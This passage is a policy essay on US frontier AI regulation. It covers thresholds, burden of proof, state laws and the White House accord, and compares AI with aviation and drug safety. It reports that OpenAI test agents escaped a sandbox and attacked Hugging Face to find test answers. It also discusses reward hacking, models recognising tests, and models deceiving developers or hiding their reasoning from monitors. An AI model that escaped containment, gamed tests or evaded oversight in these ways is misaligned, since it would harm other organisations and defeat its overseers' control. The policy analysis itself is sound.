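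A law could instead let an agency raise or lower the number. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise it but not lower it. California's law has a state department recommend changes every year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

### Capability tests and audit criteria

Rules could instead rely on tests of what a model can do, since capability is more closely tied to the danger than compute is. Many developers already use such tests in their safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, these developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training to build biological weapons. To test for that capability, a developer can have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model improves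 their success.

A good experiment of this kind takes months to set up, and the result depends on choices that a law would have to settle or delegate, such as how inexperienced the novices should be, how long they get and how much improvement is too much. The developer has to train the model first, so a test can't serve as the early filter that Heim and Koessler had in mind. Finding a dangerous capability shows that it exists, but testers may miss one because they used poor prompts or tools. Models also often recognize tests, which makes the results weaker legal evidence of how they would behave in real use.

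A single overall score would be simpler. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, merges many benchmarks into one number. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. This objection matters a lot for any law that would limit how many points a company could gain in a year. It matters less for a cap, which only requires that models with higher scores really are more capable. An overall score also hides differences between skills, so a model with a mediocre average could be excellent at hacking.

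Audits don't solve the measurement problem, although bills often treat them as a solution. A financial auditor can compare a company's books with detailed, widely accepted accounting rules. An AI auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept complete records and held back a model that failed. Researchers don't yet know whether those tests would catch a model that was deceiving its developer, and the auditor may know less about this than the company does. The Illinois law relies on accepted auditing standards, which barely exist yet for catastrophic AI risk.

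An agency could set safety standards as the science improved, if the law allowed it to. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would not allow this. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Only a new act of Congress could do that. This is a strange choice from a company that expects very rapid progress. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's preemption language and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

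### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers compare their models by loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki suggested a voluntary commitment, but a law could also use pretraining loss.

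A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. To calculate loss, the developer takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct piece, then averages the results. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gives the correct piece a probability of one half, and about 1.39 if it gives one quarter. Models with lower loss are usually more capable.

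Loss has advantages over compute as a legal measure. It reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs, and it keeps falling after models have mastered most benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It can also fall quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before.

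Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. First, it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A law that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. An official who tracked only loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years.

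The second drawback is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business. For example, it could change the schedule of the last part of training without weakening the finished product, which is what customers pay for. Deliberately scoring badly on a capabilities index would hurt the business more, because the company would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

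Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its measured loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once. But a company might also have honest reasons to train a model in a way that raises its measured loss, such as training it to predict several words at a time, and it's unclear whether that would count as cheating.

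Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and a flaw in the rewards of one can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers want. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behavior, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Kaplan also concedes that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

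Comparing companies would also be difficult. Anthropic reported a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reported 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the two used different test texts, so the numbers don't show which model predicts better. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily. They are more worried that companies would keep inventing better algorithms under a cap on loss and use them all at once when it ended. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a similar point from Anthropic's reply. Larsen and colleagues still think the cap would do more good than harm.

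A law requiring companies to report their models' loss to the government in confidence would provide a useful early warning. A legal limit based on loss alone would have let through some of the most important advances of the past three years.

### Company spending

Another option is to regulate companies by how much they spend. Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and under the FRONTIER Act, AI spending determines which companies have the heavier duties. Accountants can check the figure, and it includes spending on experiments and artificial data, which a measure based on one training run leaves out.

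The leading companies far exceed any spending threshold legislators are likely to set. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for its most demanding duties is $10 billion over three years. Anthropic would meet that threshold even if all its models stayed below 10^26 operations, but it might then avoid those duties by failing the bill's separate compute test. Congress could fix that by applying the duties to any company that meets either test.

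But regulators cannot tell from spending which model is dangerous, and spending is a poor way to find cheap imitators. A company that copied published methods, or trained its model on the outputs of a better one, could match last year's best models for a small fraction of what they cost. This gap is tolerable for most safety duties, since the biggest spenders will usually reach a new capability first, but it is serious if the worry is that many people could soon build a biological weapon with AI.

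Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the research itself, including how much of it AI performs. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026. This share may be the best early sign of AI that improves itself faster than people can follow, but it would be a poor legal trigger for now. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and another company could define "led" differently.

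### The argument that only a halt would work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, draws a much more radical conclusion from this uncertainty. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue for it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

According to one argument, developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behavior looks right, but they do not design its goals and cannot tell from the numbers what those goals are. Good behavior while a model is too weak to take control is weak evidence of how it will behave once it is strong enough. If a superintelligent model then turns out to have the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct it and try again. On this argument, a model might meet any list of legal requirements that people could write today and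 still kill everyone, so the only requirement sure to be sufficient is not to build it.

No company has published a method for proving that a superintelligent system would be safe, and none of the measures above comes close to one. People disagree much more about whether such a system would probably be hostile, but a law has to address that possibility.

A halt would also be easier to draft, because lawmakers would have to say only which activities to stop, not what makes a model safe. But they would still need a threshold to define those activities, and like any other compute threshold, it would become less effective as training became more efficient. MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would fit under that limit in about two and a half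 years. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, which is far harder to police than a data center. The commenter backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for most proposed international agreements that depend on checking compute, and another commenter thinks it means that a pause could not last as long.

A halt to AI development would still require a definition of safety, because somebody would eventually have to decide when to lift the halt, using evidence that does not exist yet. MIRI's supporters can fairly reply that if a mistake could kill everyone, it is better to decide later, with more knowledge.

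### Process and burden of proof

Lawmakers who don't want a halt can still avoid defining safety. One way is to require that, before using or releasing a model, a company write down the risks, test for them, allow outside review and keep records. The company does the detailed work because it knows the most about its own model, and the government checks that the work was done. If researchers invent a better test, the company can adopt it without waiting for Congress.

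Some of these duties can be precise. Amodei has suggested a cooling-off period of some days after a company finishes training a new frontier model. During that time, the company would not use the model for research on more capable AI. An inspector could check the dates without understanding the model's goals. But the wait would help only if the tests done in those days could find problems with the model. A company can follow every step of a process rule and still reach the wrong answer about whether its model is safe, and a company that doesn't care about safety can choose easy steps.

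The law can also decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the best available evidence suggests a 5 per cent chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. If the government has to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, it loses and the company can release the model. If the company instead has to show that the chance is below one in 10,000, it loses on the same evidence and cannot release the model.

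Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the government. As Hashim describes it, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. A government with that burden will usually lose when the science is unsettled.

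Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer, but officials still have to decide what proof to accept. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes the kinds of argument a developer could make. The simplest is that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For a weak model, this can be fairly convincing, and it requires no theory of the model's goals. The argument gets harder to make with each generation of models, and it may already fail for cyberattacks, given how well OpenAI's latest models did on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

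The developer would then have to argue either that its controls would contain even a model that tried to escape, or that the model can be trusted. Security engineers know how to test controls for weak points, but nobody has an agreed way to check whether a model can be trusted. An honest licensing office could still approve weaker models, but it would have to refuse every application for a model too capable to contain until the science improved, which is close to what MIRI wants.

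MIRI's best reply is that the office would not be that strict. The applicants would be among the world's most valuable companies, each losing money every day it waited, and the officials would have no accepted test to justify a refusal.

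## What have the measures taken so far achieved?

Several American AI safety measures are in force, but all are recent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face. California's law and President Trump's June order on testing both applied at the time, so the attack is the best evidence so far of what they can do.

### Three state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law also protects employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

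SB 53 is much less demanding than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, because it imposes no duty of reasonable care and requires no outside audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened it further before it passed. Newsom admitted that it "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

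New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, with amendments that moved it closer to California's law. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) still finds differences that could matter to companies trying to comply with both.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
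| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California's deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

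Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, imposes the same basic duties. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if people are in imminent danger, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. From 2028, Illinois will be the first state to make large frontier developers hire independent auditors every year. The legislature passed the bill days after Trump shelved his first plan for federal testing.

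The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $1 million would have covered about 13 minutes of that spending. Several violations could bring several fines, and the publicity might hurt more than the money. But a company that expected a safety report to delay an important release would have little financial reason to comply.

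Courts could also block enforcement of the frontier laws. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing its AI law, which dealt with uses such as hiring and lending, until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it. Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with a much narrower one, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The frontier laws address different risks and impose lighter duties, so they may fare better in court.

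### What SB 53 changed

The most visible result of SB 53 is a set of published safety frameworks, but most of these would exist without the law. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. California's Office of Emergency Services acknowledges in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice. It adds that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

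In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many borrowed from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The criteria are demanding, and a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, since it may do more than it writes down. But SB 53 sets no minimum quality for frameworks, so a company can comply with a poor one.

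xAI is the usual example. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI publish as much detail as its competitors do. New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules of its own and might ask for more. Bullock doubts, though, that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the US Commerce Department could.

SB 53 made existing promises enforceable. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and British members of parliament accused the company of breaking a promise. Under SB 53, a delay like that would be illegal for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It is less clear how much the law has changed what companies do. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that threshold, yet the company has continued to publish safety reports on new models, so habit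 and competition probably explain much of what companies publish.

The law also requires large developers to send Cal OES regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, a duty that had no real equivalent before. This could be the most useful part of SB 53, because a model can do damage long before the public can use it. The summaries are confidential, so people outside the state government can't tell whether officials have learned anything from them.

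Incident reports are confidential too. The public won't know how many reports companies have filed until Cal OES starts publishing anonymized totals in 2027. Even then, the totals will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that little went wrong, that companies didn't report incidents or that the definition of an incident was too narrow.

#### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI had apparently released it without those safeguards.

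OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it called the wording "ambiguous". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had written in the safety report released with the model that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but no public case followed.

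This dispute showed that companies have an incentive to write vague safety frameworks, because they have to obey what they write. If OpenAI had promised less, the Midas Project would have had no accusation to make. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Still, OpenAI had published a fairly specific plan, and before January 2026 breaking it would not have violated any AI safety law.

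California also has no routine way to check whether companies follow the policies they publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the public about the risks of their companies' work. The whistleblower protections may have made it easier for them to speak out, but nobody has shown that they did.

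#### Influence on other lawmakers

SB 53 has had a clearer effect on other legislatures. According to Bullock, some of the disclosure provisions in the June draft of the federal bill came almost word for word from SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a growing consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

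Another defense of SB 53 is that its main purpose was to give officials evidence for better laws later, not to reduce risk directly. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. The evidence gathered under SB 53 is supposed to ease that dilemma. This is a reasonable goal for a first law, but it makes missing a major incident a serious failure.

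### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a cybersecurity test onto the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

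Hundreds of AI agents escaped from one company and broke into another. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). As the law firm Goodwin (2025) summarizes the law's definition of an incident, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents hadn't injured anyone. Deception counts only if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

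Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that the 10^26 threshold also left the incident outside the rules. The law encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving models below the threshold, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If McCandlish is right, the legislature would have to fix both the threshold and the definition to be sure of hearing about the next attack.

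Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law. Wiener has a good case, because SB 1047 would have given companies 72 hours to report an incident that increased the risk of critical harm, including one where a model acted on its own or a company's controls badly failed. The July attack probably fits that description, though SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53.

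OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack anyway. The blogger harmoniousdiscourse, in *The Courtesy Regime*, argues that no law required either company to do so, and that the public learned of the escape only because both chose to be open. This is right about American AI safety law but slightly too broad, since Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, finds that the incident was reportable under European law.

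#### What older laws did

State officials then turned to laws that are not specific to AI. On August 4, a group of attorneys general pressed OpenAI for answers in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), complaining that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30.

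On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed signs that agents had already escaped and misled the public about its precautions. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

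According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of withholding details about the incidents from investigators and answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

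This is good evidence that legal compulsion gets companies to disclose information they won't volunteer. It also counts against the case for special AI laws, because an old consumer-protection statute and an ordinary subpoena produced more information than SB 53's reporting duty did. But Bonta opened the investigation after an attack that another company had noticed. With a good reporting law, the main advantage would be that officials learned of the earlier escapes before one led to a major break-in.

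The penalties under the older law may also be small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities in the case. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. A court could count many more violations, for example one for each customer the company misled. Bonta has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which would matter more than the penalties under either count.

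Some company conduct has already changed. In August OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The same month it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attack is a more likely cause of these changes than SB 53, though the law gave OpenAI something specific to propose amending.

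### What the Biden and June orders left behind

Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defense. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used this power to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results. The department never published the reports, so the public can't judge whether they were useful.

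The order had a more lasting effect through the people it brought into government. Within days of Biden's order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and by the end of the year it and its British counterpart had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. There is no public evidence that the tests changed much about either model. But the institute survived the order's cancellation, so when the government became worried about AI again in 2026, it already had some people who knew how to test a model.

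The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the voluntary tests under Trump's June 2026 order, can compare a model's methods with secret information that private testers can't see. Because the tests are classified, the public can't tell how many models companies have submitted or whether the results have delayed a release.

The program also covers only models that a company is preparing to release, a gap that better staff or more cooperation would not close. The agents that attacked Hugging Face about six weeks after Trump signed the order ran on experimental models during internal testing. Even if OpenAI had given the NSA every model it planned to release, the agency might not have seen these models before they escaped.

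### The order against Fable 5

On June 12 the administration went much further with its export-control order against Fable 5, a model in Anthropic's powerful Mythos class. Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, even if nothing leaves the country. This helps explain how the Commerce Department could reach people using the model in the United States. An online service can't easily establish every customer's nationality, which is probably why everyone lost access to Fable 5 under an order about foreigners.

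The administration had a serious reason to act. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities alarmed senior officials who had previously dismissed AI risks. A specific vulnerability then prompted the June decision, although people disagree about how serious it was. If it was as serious as officials feared, waiting would have been dangerous, because a hostile government might need only a few days with the model to find weaknesses in American networks. Congress had given the administration no emergency power made for AI, and compliance with the order Trump had just signed was voluntary, so officials used the strongest tool they had. Bullock accepts that the decision may have been wise.

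The tool was badly suited to the danger because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but stopped a Canadian hospital from using it to find security flaws in its own systems. An order aimed at the danger could have required Anthropic to remove only the model's hacking abilities, or to limit them to customers it had checked.

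Bullock also calls the legal authority potentially questionable. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that letting customers use software over the internet, without downloading it, generally doesn't count as exporting it. A company might have used this advice to challenge the order, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review. The lack of due process let the government move fast but would also have made a mistake hard to correct.

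Other developers also learned little about what would bring the same treatment on them, because Fable 5 had not failed any published test. Much of the online debate became speculation about the administration's motives and Anthropic's executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "MAGA bogeyman". The order may have had nothing to do with that hostility. But without stated criteria, the administration could not easily prove this, and a company on better terms with the president could hope for gentler treatment.

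Anthropic was offering a newer version, Fable 5.2, to the public by November, so the order did not keep this class of model off the market for long. A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it to repair software. Nobody outside the government can tell whether they did, or whether the order prevented an attack.

The two June orders show the choice a president faces without a suitable statute. The administration could invite companies to cooperate or use a very strong power designed for something else. It had no clear authority for measures in between, such as making Anthropic fix a particular flaw within a week or accept an inspector while it did so. Bullock expects more improvised decisions of this kind, with security agencies increasingly in charge, unless Congress passes a law.

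A statute would not guarantee good judgment, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would at least come with written reasons and a time limit.

### The White House accord

The pact that Trump called "morally binding" is now usually called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Under the accord, each company that trains frontier models should have four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

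- Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. These should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

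On paper, the accord covers more than California's SB 53. SB 53 requires no outside audit, and its definition of an incident did not cover the kind of hacking that the accord specifically mentions. But the accord has no penalties, so a company that skipped a layer would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

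In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments, and nine more joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 52 per cent overall, but only 17 per cent for protecting models from theft. OpenAI scored highest overall, with 83 per cent. The researchers could grade only what companies had disclosed, and a company with excellent security might sensibly keep the details secret. Still, the wide spread in scores suggests that voluntary promises work best on companies that already want to keep them.

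Companies have made some progress since September. They had begun work on the accord's checks by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. They have since set themselves deadlines in December and January, and journalists and members of Congress can check whether the companies meet them.

Anthropic has gone furthest in public by starting to work with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. It would probably have done this without the accord, because it had already committed to the idea, as Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei believes that good practices at one company can spread to others through competition for staff and customers. The accord may help these practices spread if competitors now have to explain why their evaluators have less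 access.

OpenAI's record gives reason to doubt the fourth layer. Since September 2024, its board has had an independent safety committee that can delay a release. On the day Trump signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee either did not hear the warnings or did not get the company to act on them.

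An outside auditor might do better, because the company's managers can't order the auditor to drop a subject. But the company will choose and pay the auditor, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the results. In January the public may learn that every company has passed its first audit but have no way to find out what the auditors tested.

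## How did safety regulation fare in other technologies?

The oldest American law on frontier AI has been in force for less than a year, so both sides of the debate draw evidence from older technologies. Supporters of regulation often cite aviation, while critics cite drugs and nuclear power. Both sides have good examples, because safety regulation has worked very well in some industries and badly in others. We need to know why the results differed before we can apply them to AI.

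### Aviation

Three federal agencies share the main safety work in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and certifies aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence, but it doesn't regulate airlines, so it has no rules of its own to defend. NASA, which can't punish pilots or airlines, collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses.

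The reporting system grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) reports that six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines. AOPA, a pilots' association, writes that United had reported the incident to the FAA, which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

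NASA and the FAA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics who report an incident within ten days get limited immunity from penalties, and the FAA may not ask NASA who they are. NASA has received more than two million reports and used them to issue over 6,000 safety alerts. The reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during takeoff and landing.

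Flying has become much safer since then. The figures below, from MIT News and Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020), cover commercial flights worldwide.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

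The risk fell to about a fortieth of its old level in half a century. Regulators deserve only part of the credit, because engines, radar and flight simulators also improved, and airlines had a strong commercial reason to avoid crashes. But regulators helped good technology spread. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

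### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. Good Morning America reports that Congress mandated this program and that critics blamed it for a conflict of interest at Boeing.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software that could push the plane's nose down repeatedly if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The company also got the FAA to agree to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Soon afterwards the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency sent pilots instructions but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed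 in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) blamed both Boeing and the FAA. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the plane "was compliant and not safe, and people died". The report came from the Democratic majority, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*, but Congress tightened the delegation program with bipartisan support in December 2020.

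The FAA had far more expertise and legal power than any AI regulator has today, and it still missed a fatal flaw when it relied too much on the company. AI regulators would have to rely on companies even more. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would at least work for outside firms, but the developers would pay them.

The rest of the system worked better. Investigators traced the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to the software within months, and the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. Officials could tell something was wrong because two nearly new planes had crashed in similar ways.

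### Drugs

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, objected to the sedative thalidomide and kept asking for better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe, but only a few in the United States. Kelsey stopped it under a 1938 law, though people often credit the stronger law that Congress passed in 1962. The 1962 law requires a company to prove that a drug works, using well-controlled studies, and to wait for the FDA's approval.

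Critics think the 1962 law led to more deaths than it prevented. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies introduced over 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Some of the drugs that were never introduced probably would not have worked. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962 and by 1984 had found 1,051 ineffective. The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before the law passed.

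Delays in approving drugs can kill people, but the deaths are hard to count. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type were safer, though, and Americans got several of them years late.

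The best evidence on approval speed comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and use them to hire more reviewers. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that later proved unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. The FDA had therefore been too slow, and more staff helped. The FDA still required the same kind of evidence, so this doesn't show that requiring approval was a mistake.

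FDA approval does not catch every dangerous drug. The agency approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist, David Graham, estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

### Nuclear power

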